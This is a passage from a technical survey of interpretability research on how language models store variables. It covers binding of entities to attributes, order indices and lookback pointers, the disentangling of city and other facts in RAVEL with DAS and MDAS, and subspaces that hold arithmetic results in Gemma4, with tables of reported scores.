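| Who likes which food | 0.80 |
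| Which shape has which colour | 0.71 |
| Whose biography is whose | 0.47 |
| Zero vectors | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The biographies were likely to do badly because each is about a sentence long, and a vector from a single token cannot represent a whole sentence.

Exchanging tags also affects later reasoning. In one test, the text said where Elizabeth lives, the question said which colour the inhabitants of various cities like, and the model had to name Elizabeth's colour. Exchanging one set of tags in LLaMA-65b cut accuracy from 0.73–0.79 to 0.24–0.28, and exchanging both sets brought it back to 0.71–0.77. Across the Pythia and LLaMA families, the interventions worked better in larger models.

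Feng and Steinhardt found one clear exception to the tag hypothesis. In a multiple-choice task, the prompt listed options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review. They used Tulu-13b, an instruction-tuned model, because LLaMA-30b could not do the task. The source prompt had the same options in the same order but with the letters swapped. Copying only the states at the end of each option, the "ative" of "Negative" and the space after it, was enough to change the answer almost completely. Under the tag hypothesis, those tokens hold the option and its tag, which are the same in both prompts, so the copy should have had no effect. Instead, this model had stored the letter itself with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*.

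### The order of the boxes

The example of the coffee and the stone comes from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. Their texts list seven boxes, and they studied the state at the box label in the final query, the "Z" of "Box Z contains the". They collected these states from 1,000 texts, computed the principal components and kept the first two. In layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the first component arranged the boxes in their order of mention, regardless of their labels and contents. Dai and colleagues call a box's position in this order its *ordering ID*. A plainer name is "order index", which is 0 for the first box.

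To test whether the direction was causal, Dai and colleagues moved the state at "Z" along the first component in equal steps while holding the second component's contribution fixed. In one text, the boxes contained, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The model answered "coffee" with no intervention, "stone" after one step, "map" after two or three steps, and "string", "watch" and "meat" after four, five and six steps.

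The third step should have given "coat". Dai and colleagues explain such misses by noting that each index covers a stretch of the line, so a step of fixed length can fall short or overshoot. In the three texts they print for this dataset, 15 of the 18 edits gave the predicted item, and the other three were off by one box. These texts are illustrations, so the count is not a success rate. Plots over the full datasets show the same pattern. An item's score peaked when the number of steps roughly matched its index, and after three steps the item with index 3 was the main answer.

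The result does not depend much on the method. Independent component analysis, another way to split the states into components, gave similar results. So did partial least squares, which finds directions that predict the order. Dai and colleagues also found the pattern in Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code.

An apparent order index could just be the token's position in the text. To check this, Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which moved every box to a later token without changing the order. The coordinate along the first component correlated strongly with the order of the boxes and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

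### Pointers and the tokens they lead to

Neither averaging nor principal components uses the model's output to find a subspace. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) instead chose their subspaces with a counterfactual objective, as DAS does. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question asks what one character believes a container holds, and the correct answer is "unknown" if that character could not have seen it being filled. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with further experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

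Their search works as follows.

1. They store the states at one layer and token for 500 stories and compute the singular vectors, a set of orthonormal directions that together account for the variation in those states.
2. Each singular vector gets a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the state along it comes from the source.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the model's score for the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. A penalty on the sum of the weights favours small subspaces.
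4. Each weight is then rounded to 0 or 1.

The final swap uses the formula from the first section, with the chosen singular vectors as the columns of R. Unlike DAS, this search picks directions from a fixed list and cannot rotate them. This makes overfitting less likely, but a variable that isn't aligned with the singular vectors would take up more dimensions than necessary. The penalty determines the number of dimensions. Prakash and colleagues describe the subspaces as low-rank.

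In the algorithm Prakash and colleagues tested, every character, object and drink gets an order index. At each drink's token, the model stores the drink's own index with copies of the indices of the drink's character and object. The model then copies the indices of the character and object named in the question to the last token of the prompt. Attention uses these indices as a pointer to find the drink token with matching indices and retrieve that drink's order index. It then uses the drink's index as a second pointer to retrieve the drink's name. They call each of these retrievals a *lookback*.

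To see the second lookback at work, suppose the base question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee", the second drink in the story. The source story has its two sentences in the opposite order and new drinks, and its answer is "tea", now the first drink. Copying the state at the last token from source to base could have three outcomes:

- The answer stays "coffee", if the copied state does not matter at that layer.
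- It becomes "tea", if the state already holds the word.
- It becomes "beer", if the state holds a pointer to the first drink.

"Beer" is not the answer to either prompt, so it is hard to explain without a pointer. Prakash and colleagues got "beer" when they copied the state at any layer from 34 to 52, and "tea" in all 80 test pairs when they copied it after layer 56. Copying only the chosen subspace worked as well as copying the full state. The model therefore seems to hold a pointer up to about layer 52 and to replace it with the word by layer 56.

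Prakash and colleagues also tested the algorithm with two interventions. Changing the indices at the character and object tokens changes both copies, the one at the drink and the one at the end of the prompt. The copies still match, so the answer should stay the same. If the experimenter also freezes the state at the drink tokens, only the copy at the end changes. The copies then no longer match as before, and the answer should switch to the other drink. They observed both results, with the switch occurring for changes in layers 20 to 34.

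All these results come from two-character stories on which the model answers correctly. They support an order-based pointer for lists of two.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies texts in which the contents of boxes change. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes with one classifier for each of 100 objects could not recover an overall record of the boxes' contents from the final token. This would be expected if the information stays at earlier tokens until a question requires it, but a failed probe is only weak evidence that the final token lacks the information.

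### Three ways to find the coffee

Does order still work in a long list? Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists with 3 to 20 groups, where a group is one clause such as "the coffee is in Box Z". They wrote three hypotheses as small algorithms, each with one variable that the question sets:

- **Positional.** Set P to the place in the list of the group that the question is about. Output the item in the group at place P.
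- **Lexical.** Set L to the box named in the question. Output the item in the group that contains L.
- **Reflexive.** Set R to a pointer that leads to the item itself. Output that item if it occurs in the text.

The reflexive algorithm uses a pointer to the answer to find the answer. This seemingly circular method makes sense because attention in these models only runs backwards. In "The coffee is in Box Z", the state at "coffee" cannot contain anything about Box Z, which comes later, so a search for "the item tagged with Box Z" would find nothing at "coffee". But the model can copy a pointer to "coffee" forward to "Z", then to the "Z" in the question, and then to the last token. From there, the model follows the pointer back to "coffee" and retrieves the word.

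On an ordinary text all three algorithms give the right answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of inputs on which they differ. Applied to the boxes, their design looks like this:

- **Base:** coffee in Z, stone in M, map in H, coat in L. What is in Box L? (coat)
- **Source:** coffee in M, map in Z, stone in H, coat in L. What is in Box Z? (map)

| Variable copied from the source | Its value | Answer on the base text |
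|---|---|---|
| P | second group | stone |
| L | Box Z | coffee |
| R | pointer to "map" | map |
| None | | coat |

Each outcome matches exactly one hypothesis. The experimenters copied the whole state at the last token, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. They did not search for a subspace, so they have no dimension to report. The method shows which variables the state contains but not which directions encode them.

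Because "map" is also the answer to the source question, the copied state might hold the finished answer rather than a pointer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source texts whose answer does not occur in the base text. The model should still give the source's answer if the state holds that answer, but not if it holds a pointer, which would have nothing to point to in the base text. At the chosen layer, the model did not give the source's answer. One layer later it did, so the earlier result was not due to a general block on words missing from the base text.

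The experiments covered nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks: which box holds which item, and who plays which music on which instrument. Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b were also tested on eight other tasks, including who drove which vehicle to which place and who put which chemical in which vessel.

With 20 groups, the positional variable almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many of the other answers matched none of the three hypotheses but came from groups near the copied position, as if the model represented position only approximately.

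Word order determines which of the other two mechanisms compensates. The model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the question asks for the first item mentioned in each group, and mostly on the lexical mechanism when it asks for the last. For example, after "The coffee is in Box Z", the question "What is in Box Z?" asks for the first item, so the model relies on the reflexive mechanism. When a group has three items and the question asks for the middle one, the model uses both.

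Attention-blocking experiments support this account. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the box name in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that, in layers 8 to 12, accuracy on such questions fell to 6 per cent. For questions that use the lexical mechanism, accuracy was still 90 per cent when they blocked attention from the question's key word to every entity in the list at all layers. The model can get a lexical pointer from the word in the question alone, but it has to get a reflexive pointer from the list.

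### How the mix changes as the list grows

In Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b, Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20. The positional mechanism kept its strength at both ends of the list, but in the middle it weakened steadily as they added groups. To check whether the longer text was responsible, they padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences until every text was as long as one with 20 groups. The pattern hardly changed, which suggests that the number of groups caused the weakening.

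This may be because, as lists get longer, the groups get closer together on the line that Dai and colleagues found with seven boxes. A linear probe on the states could tell the first and last groups apart from the rest, but it confused those in the middle, and more so in longer lists.

Adding up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, about 10,000 in all, weakened the lexical mechanism in Gemma-2-2b and slightly strengthened the positional one. Positional information also became less precise, and in the first half of the list it carried almost no information except about the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts. That is plausible, but they showed the effect in only one small model on one task.

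To see how well the three mechanisms together describe the model, they combined them in one formula. If the copied variables point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R, the score of group i is

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ changes with i_P, so the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to one group and nothing to the rest. For 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and three that set the width.

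For each of the 8,000 ways to choose the three groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over 150 interventions. They fitted the formula on 70 per cent of these averages, held out 15 per cent for testing, and scored the match by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two distributions are identical. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2b on the musical-instrument task.

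| Version of the formula | Question asks for first thing | Middle thing | Last thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, position as a single exact place | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
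| Position only, as a single exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the second-last version represents the prevailing view of binding, and they stress that it does worse than equal probabilities. That comparison is a little unfair, because a formula that puts all its probability on one group is penalized heavily for every near miss. The bell curve is a fairer test of position, and on its own it reaches 0.69 to 0.84. That is still well below the full formula, so the results still support three mechanisms. However, the 0.95 describes averages over many interventions, so it is weaker evidence of how well the formula would predict a single answer.

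### Order index and binding ID

It is hard to tell from the usual texts whether the tag and the order index are the same variable, because they always have the same value in a list with one item per box. Feng and Steinhardt number their tags by order of mention. Their position test does not separate the two either, because making a state appear at a different place in the text does not change its contents, including any order index the model has already written into it.

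Dai and colleagues partly separated order of mention from binding. They rewrote their texts so that the items and boxes were unrelated, with an apple in one place and Box E somewhere else, but kept the order of mention. The positions of items and boxes along the first component still correlated strongly, though slightly less than in the original texts. The component therefore encodes order even when the items and boxes are not bound to each other.

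On this evidence, the order index and the binding ID are two different variables. Every item on a list has an order index. A binding ID is whatever the model matches to connect an entity with its attribute. In short lists that is mostly the order index, which is why pushing the state along the order line changes the answer. It can also be a letter, as in the multiple-choice model, or a name, as in the lexical mechanism. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they only inferred the change in binding from the model's answers.

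Texts with several items in one box could show whether the first component records binding or only order, because an item and its box can have different order indices there. Dai and colleagues tested such texts, for example with seven items in three boxes. Along the first component, items lay closer to their own box than to other boxes, and this distance alone identified the true pairs better than distance along any other component. This result is consistent with the component recording binding, but order alone would also bring true pairs closer together, because later items were in later boxes in all these texts. A text that put the first and last items in the same box would be a better test.

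## Facts about an entity, such as a city's country

In the binding texts, the prompt gives the contents of each box, but a language model learns other facts in training. It can complete "Paris is in the country of" with "France", and it can also name the city's continent, language and timezone. Much of this information is probably in the state at the last token of the city's name. A search may therefore find a subspace where swapping in another city's values changes the country, but the swap may also change the other facts.

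Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset to test whether the facts can be separated. The name stands for "Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models". The dataset covers five types of entity:

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, timezone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
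| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, third-person singular, pronunciation |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

The experiments used Llama-2-7B and kept only the entities and prompts on which it was accurate. For cities, this left 800 names and 90 prompt templates, with an accuracy of 97.1 per cent.

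### Changing the country and nothing else

Take Paris as the base, Tokyo as the source and the country as the target attribute. The test then runs as follows.

1. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence that mentions Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and stores the state at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. The model runs on "Paris is in the country of". At the last token of "Paris", in the same layer, Tokyo's values replace those of Paris inside the country subspace.
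3. The model finishes the sentence, and the experimenter notes the country.
4. The experimenter repeats the swap on prompts that ask for the continent and the language of Paris.

The swap has to meet two demands, and each has its own score. **Cause** is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value when the prompt asks for the target attribute. **Iso**, short for isolation, is the share after which the model still gives the base's value when the prompt asks for a different attribute, averaged over the other attributes. The combined score, **Disentangle**, is the mean of the two. With only three attributes, the Paris example could come out in these ways:

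| Country | Continent | Language | Likely meaning | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Europe | French | The subspace carries the country alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | Asia | Japanese | It carries the whole city, or the model works out the rest from the country | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Japan | Europe | Japanese | Country and language go together | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| France | Europe | French | It carries nothing these answers depend on | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
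| France | Asia | French | It carries the continent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An intervention that does nothing therefore scores about 0.5, so a Disentangle score has to be well above that to mean much. Iso is an average, so it can also be high when the intervention fails on one attribute. A city has five attributes besides its country, so a subspace that always changed the language along with the country but left the other four alone would still have an Iso of 0.80.

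### Scores in Llama-2-7B

Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the target attribute. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, MDAS, whose loss has two parts. The first rewards the source's value when the prompt asks for the target attribute. The second rewards the base's value when the prompt asks for any other attribute, averaged over those attributes.

They compared both with several other ways of choosing what to swap:

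- A *neuron mask* learns which individual neurons to swap, from the same kind of training pairs as DAS. It also has a multi-task version.
- An *adversarial probe* looks for the subspace whose removal does most to stop a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.
- A sparse autoencoder and principal components each supply a list of features without any labels, and a linear classifier then picks the features that predict the attribute.

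The table gives percentages. The two country columns come from cities not used in the search, and the last two columns average over all attributes and entity types.

| Method | Country: Cause | Country: Iso | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | 73.0 | 58.6 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
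| Neuron mask | 70.6 | 44.8 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 55.8 | 38.2 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0 | 40.4 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Principal components | 58.6 | 36.3 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Whole state | | | 40.5 | 39.5 |

DAS is the best method for changing a city's country, but it usually changes other facts too. MDAS scores 18 points lower than DAS on Cause and 53 points higher on Iso. So in this model, a city's country can change largely on its own in roughly two cases out of three.

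In overall score, the sparse autoencoder, the probe and the principal components do about as well as an intervention that does nothing, or worse. Even MDAS is only 10 to 16 points above that level, and its scores vary widely by entity type. On new entities it scores 73.4 for cities but 49.5 for verbs. Huang and colleagues point out that the autoencoder is at a disadvantage because it reconstructs the state imperfectly, so a swap through it introduces errors.

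As in the first section, accurate decoding did not guarantee a strong causal effect. A linear probe on layer 7 predicted the continent of an unseen city with 96 per cent accuracy. Swapping the adversarial probe's subspace in layer 16, the layer used for cities, changed the continent in only 21 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for MDAS.

Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, out of the 4,096 in Llama-2-7B's state. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score. MDAS could do well with about 4 per cent of the dimensions, but for most attributes 512 or 2,048 gave the best Disentangle score. These subspaces are much larger than the single direction that was enough for sentiment, though some increase is expected because the dataset has 158 countries and sentiment had two values.

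In the early layers, the country subspaces that MDAS found did not work for unseen cities. From layer 8 they changed the country fairly reliably, but Iso was only about 0.5. Iso rose to 0.8 by layer 16, where the combined score peaked.

### Attributes that stayed entangled

With ordinary DAS, almost any swap on a city also changed its continent and timezone. For instance, swapping the continent subspace changed the timezone 62 per cent of the time. One reason is that many timezones begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so the answers to both questions can start the same way.

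Another possible reason is that a country determines its continent. The Iso score rewards an intervention that moves Paris to Japan but leaves it in Europe, which is impossible. If later layers infer the continent from the country, intervening on the correct country subspace would change both and lower the score. A low Iso score can therefore mean either that the search found the wrong subspace or that the model reasons consistently. In Llama-2-7B, MDAS separated continent and timezone from the other attributes much better than DAS did, so these facts do not seem to depend entirely on the country at layer 16. Alternatively, MDAS may have found only the part of the country representation that the model uses to answer the country question.

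MDAS could not separate two pairs of attributes, one of which was country and language. On new prompts, DAS changed the language in 54.0 per cent of cases but had an Iso of 27.7. MDAS had an Iso of 90.3 but changed the language in only 20.0 per cent of cases, so it protected the other attributes mostly by failing to change the language. Huang and colleagues describe such side effects as seemingly unavoidable. A city's country does not strictly determine its language, but the two go together so often that the model may store them together or infer one from the other.

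The result for the other pair, latitude and longitude, is harder to explain by correlation. Huang and colleagues chose these attributes because they are only weakly correlated but both have numbers as answers. This shared format may explain the result, or the model may have a single representation of a city's location and derive both numbers from it.

All five methods that trained on attribute labels or on the model's answers had trouble separating the same pairs. The difficulty is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one search method, though all five used the same dataset.

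On unseen verbs, DAS changed the past tense in 92.0 per cent of cases but had an Iso of 11.9. MDAS raised Iso to 88.4 but changed the past tense in only 1.2 per cent of cases. This would be expected if the model derives the past tense from the verb's identity, because there would then be no separate past-tense variable to swap. For Nobel laureates outside the training set, no method changed more than 2.3 per cent of birth years, so a subspace that worked for some laureates did not carry the birth years of others.

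### Letting the search choose the token

Huang and colleagues swapped the state only at the last token of the name, and suggested that future work try other tokens. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice of tokens with a second transformer. Its inputs are a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's states on both prompts, and it selects which tokens to pair up and a 128-dimensional subspace. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, with a separate HyperDAS trained for each entity type.

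| Entity type | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso | HyperDAS: Cause | HyperDAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 95.1 |
| Occupation | 50.7 | 88.1 | 50.4 | 99.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| Verb | 74.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 98.9 |

The average Disentangle score rose from 76.0 to 84.7. Cause improved for cities, objects and verbs, but not for laureates or occupations.

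HyperDAS can choose a different subspace for every pair of prompts, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has one fixed country subspace. If it could detect which attribute the base prompt asks about, it could also learn to intervene only when that attribute matched the target, which would make Iso nearly perfect without separating the attributes. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid that part of the base prompt from HyperDAS.

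They also worried about where HyperDAS read and wrote. For three-token city names, it usually took information from the last token of the source name and put it into the second-last token of the base name. If a fact sits at one place, reading and writing should both happen there. A variant that had to treat the two prompts alike averaged only 76.9, about the same as MDAS, but most of the drop from the original HyperDAS came from verbs. On cities, the variant scored 76.9 on Cause and 90.9 on Iso, so the city result does not depend on the mismatch.

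Separating latitude from longitude remained a problem. The vectors with which HyperDAS sets its subspace were almost the same for the two attributes.

### Current figures

Recent comparisons mostly use the part of RAVEL about the country, continent and language of cities, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes in its wider benchmark of interpretability methods. Half of MIB's test pairs have a prompt about the swapped attribute, and the other half have a prompt about a different one. MIB therefore reports a single accuracy that covers both changing the swapped attribute and leaving the others unchanged.

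*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) compares a new method, PSI, with MIB's published scores. PSI learns a subspace as DAS does, but its training targets are the model's own probabilities over a list of possible answers, so it needs no correct labels. The table gives accuracy in the best layer, in per cent.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | Country | Language |
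|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| PSI | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| Neuron mask | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole state | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |

The random subspace is the baseline, and its score is highest for continents, probably because two cities often share a continent. DAS beats this baseline by 21 to 23 points for the continent but only 13 to 16 for the country or the language, so the country is still hard to change on its own. The best-layer scores also overstate how well DAS does across layers. Averaged over layers, it scores 57 and 58 for the country in the two models.

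PSI scores lower than DAS throughout. Muratore and Mathis attribute this to the probabilities PSI learns from, which were often spread thinly over the answer list. The correct continent was the most likely entry for only 43.8 per cent of the prompts that asked for one.

Sparse autoencoders have mostly done poorly on this task. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used four autoencoders to try to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. The autoencoders struggled to match plain neurons, and none came close to DAS. A newer design, *AdaptiveK* (2025), reached a Cause score of 0.6 and an Iso score of 0.65, with a Cause score about twice that of other autoencoders of similar sparsity. That version of the test selects and edits features differently, so its scores can't be used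 to rank AdaptiveK against DAS.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used the MDAS loss to search Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that encodes a city's language, and found that intervening worked best at layer 14. The intervention had to leave the city's continent and timezone unchanged, but it did not have to preserve the country, which Huang and colleagues found the hardest attribute to separate from language.

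Dropping the assumption that a variable occupies a flat subspace may bring larger gains. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team improved substantially on MIB's baselines for locating variables by using non-linear maps of the state. However, Muratore and Mathis used only linear maps because a more flexible map can do more of the computation itself, so its success shows less about the model.

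## Sums, digits and carries in arithmetic

A model can recall a city's country from training, but it usually has to compute a sum such as 17 + 35. Two natural targets for a subspace search are the result of the sum and the *carry*, the 1 that moves from the units column to the tens column when the units add up to 10 or more. Subspace searches have found the result in several recent models but have mostly failed to find the carry.

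### Twenty-two directions that hold the answer

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma4-12B-it, an instruction-tuned Google model that accepts text and images. They used addition and subtraction problems, either typed or drawn as black characters on a white image, which gave four conditions. All numbers, including the answers, lay between 0 and 99, which allows 5,050 problems for each operation. Text and images pass through the same residual stream in this model, so it makes sense to ask whether a number occupies the same directions in both.

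The DAS search used the state at the last token of the prompt, after layer 43 of 48. Linear probes could read the result at earlier tokens too, but swaps had the most effect at the last one. Gemma4 writes numbers one digit at a time, and an intervention counted as a success only if the model then wrote the source's whole answer. If the base is 17 + 14 and the source is 17 + 35, the model has to write "5" and then "2". The base and source always had different answers, so an intervention that did nothing would score zero.

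Juan and colleagues compared subspaces of 16, 22 and 32 dimensions. A preliminary sweep had favoured 32, so they looked for the smallest size that kept at least 90 per cent of the 32-dimensional subspace's accuracy in all four conditions. Sixteen dimensions fell short in two conditions, and 22 passed in all four. The choice of 22 therefore depends on the threshold and the three candidates, and is not a measurement of how many dimensions Gemma4 uses for numbers.

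With 22 dimensions, the swap produced the source's full answer in 83.1 per cent of cases for typed addition, 86.2 for typed subtraction, 74.7 for addition in images and 69.3 for subtraction in images.

### The digit to write now and the digit to write next

A subspace this close to the end of the model might hold only the digit that the model is about to output. The model chooses a token by comparing its final state with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, including the ten digits. Each digit is distinguished from the others by how its vector differs from the average of the ten. These ten differences add up to zero, so they span nine dimensions rather than ten. Juan and colleagues call this space the digit readout.

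They first removed the readout from the learned subspaces and repeated the swaps. As a control, they removed nine random dimensions instead. The table shows the percentage of full answers that were correct on a test set of 128 pairs.

| Condition | Full subspace | Readout removed | Random dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed addition | 82.6 | 0.8 | 63.4 |
| Typed subtraction | 86.5 | 0.0 | 79.1 |
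| Addition in images | 74.7 | 0.5 | 33.9 |
| Subtraction in images | 69.5 | 0.3 | 56.0 |

The swap clearly depends on the readout. To see what else the subspace contains, Juan and colleagues rotated its 22 axes so that nine of them contained all of its overlap with the readout. The other 13 are at right angles to the readout, so the output layer cannot read them directly. The nine axes lie only partly along the readout. Between 9.8 and 11.0 per cent of the total squared length of the 22 axes lies along it, which is about a quarter of the squared length of each of the nine.

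Swapping only the nine directions changed the first digit to the source's in 94.7 per cent of cases. Swapping only the 13 did so in 14.0 per cent, and produced the source's full answer in only 3.2 to 6.4 per cent. Yet the 13 directions still carry information about which number the answer is. Juan and colleagues suspected that the difference was in timing. A model that writes 52 has to produce the 5 first, but it may already represent the 2 that comes next.

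They tested this by giving the model parts of two different answers:

1. The base is a sum such as 17 + 14, with the answer 31.
2. Two sources have answers that share their first digit, such as 52 and 57.
3. The nine readout-aligned coordinates come from the run for 52, and the other 13 come from the run for 57.
4. The model writes its answer with no further intervention.

When both parts came from 52, the model wrote 52 in 79.9 per cent of cases. When the 13 directions came from 57, it wrote 57 in 69.2 per cent of cases and 52 in only 3.7 per cent. When they came from an unrelated number, it wrote 57 in 8.9 per cent. The probability of the first digit was almost the same whether the parts matched (0.963) or not (0.965). In a separate test, the experimenters supplied the first digit and looked only at the second. The model's most likely second digit was the one from the 13 directions, here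 7, in 77.6 per cent of cases.

The edit changed only the state before the first digit, so attention had to carry its effect to the second digit. Layers 44 and 45 were the first at which attention could read the edited state. While the model was processing the first digit, the effect was barely visible in the readout directions at layer 44 and strong at layer 45.

A harder version used sources that differed in both digits, such as 52 and 67. The expected output in that example is 57, which is not the answer to any of the three sums. The model produced this hybrid in 51.6 per cent of cases, compared with 74.5 per cent for the full answer when both parts came from one source.

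The 13 directions seem to hold the number the model is going to write, wherever that number came from. When Juan and colleagues gave the model a prompt that requires no arithmetic, such as "Repeat this number: 43 =", the states were arranged in much the same way along these directions. The experiments therefore show where Gemma4 keeps a result but reveal little about how it adds.

Juan and colleagues repeated the main steps on Ministral-3-14B, a model from a different family, with weaker results. Swaps in 32 dimensions produced the full answer in only 29.9 to 40.1 per cent of cases, and doubling the dimension helped little. The timing pattern did appear. Replacing the 23 directions outside the readout with those from a different number raised the rate at which the model chose that number's second digit from 5.3 to 38.9 per cent, and the probability of the first digit fell by less than one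 percentage point.

### Is it the same subspace in an image?

To test this, Juan and colleagues learned the directions on typed sums and used them to swap between two sums in images. They scored these transfers on a scale where 0 per cent means no better than a random subspace of the same size and 100 per cent means as good as the subspace learned for images. In a second method, they measured how the state changes between two typed sums, converted that change with a fitted rotation, and applied it to an image run along the directions learned for images. A final version also multiplied the change by one fitted number.

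| From and to | Directions reused | Change rotated | Change rotated and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, addition | 30.3 | 53.1 | 79.1 |
| Text to image, subtraction | 53.4 | 81.1 | 98.3 |
| Image to text, addition | 59.9 | 70.4 | 95.0 |
| Image to text, subtraction | 69.2 | 82.8 | 93.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 71.8 | 91.4 |

Subspaces learned on text did much worse in images than subspaces learned on images did in text, with an average of 53.2 per cent across the two. Reusing subspaces for the other operation within the same format worked better, at 77.3 per cent on average.

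The first column measures whether text and images use the same directions, while the last measures whether numbers have the same arrangement relative to one another inside two separately learned subspaces. The rise from 53.2 to 91.4 per cent therefore does not show that the text directions work in images. Gemma4 seems to arrange the numbers similarly in both formats, but along partly different directions.

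Juan and colleagues evaluated the rotation on sums they had not used to fit it, and random rotations recovered about 0 per cent. These checks matter because a rotation in 22 dimensions has 231 adjustable numbers and might otherwise match almost anything. An unrestricted linear map, with more than twice as many adjustable numbers, reached 96.3 per cent, only slightly better than the rotation and rescaling.

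The rescaling matters because changing the number moves the state less in images than in text. The fitted factor was about 0.65 from text to image and 1.28 from image to text. A least-squares fit shrinks the factor in both directions when the match is imperfect, so the two are not reciprocals. Combining them gives a change in images about 0.7 times as long as in text.

### Numbers on a circle

A popular account holds that models represent numbers as points on circles. On a clock face with ten hours, each step is 36 degrees, and 7, 17 and 27 sit at the same point, so the angle gives the last digit. A second circle with 100 steps gives every number from 0 to 99 its own point. The cosine and sine of the angle are enough to store a position on a circle, and researchers call these coordinates *Fourier features*. Circles suit addition because angles add. On the ten-hour clock, 7 is at 252 degrees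 and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

Gemma4 does arrange its results in this way. In the plane for the ten-step circle, the states for results with different last digits barely separate at layer 34, begin to form a ring at layer 35, and form a clear one by layer 38. To test whether later layers use the ring, Juan and colleagues sorted the directions of a learned subspace by how closely they aligned with the Fourier planes, then swapped only the most closely aligned ones.

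| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma4-12B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the subspace | 16 | 22 |
| Effect recovered by the 11 most Fourier-aligned directions | 84% | 23% |
| Effect recovered by the other directions alone | little | 7% |
| Average overlap of the 11 directions with the Fourier planes | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Steering along Fourier directions gives the intended value | 52% | about 5% (chance) |

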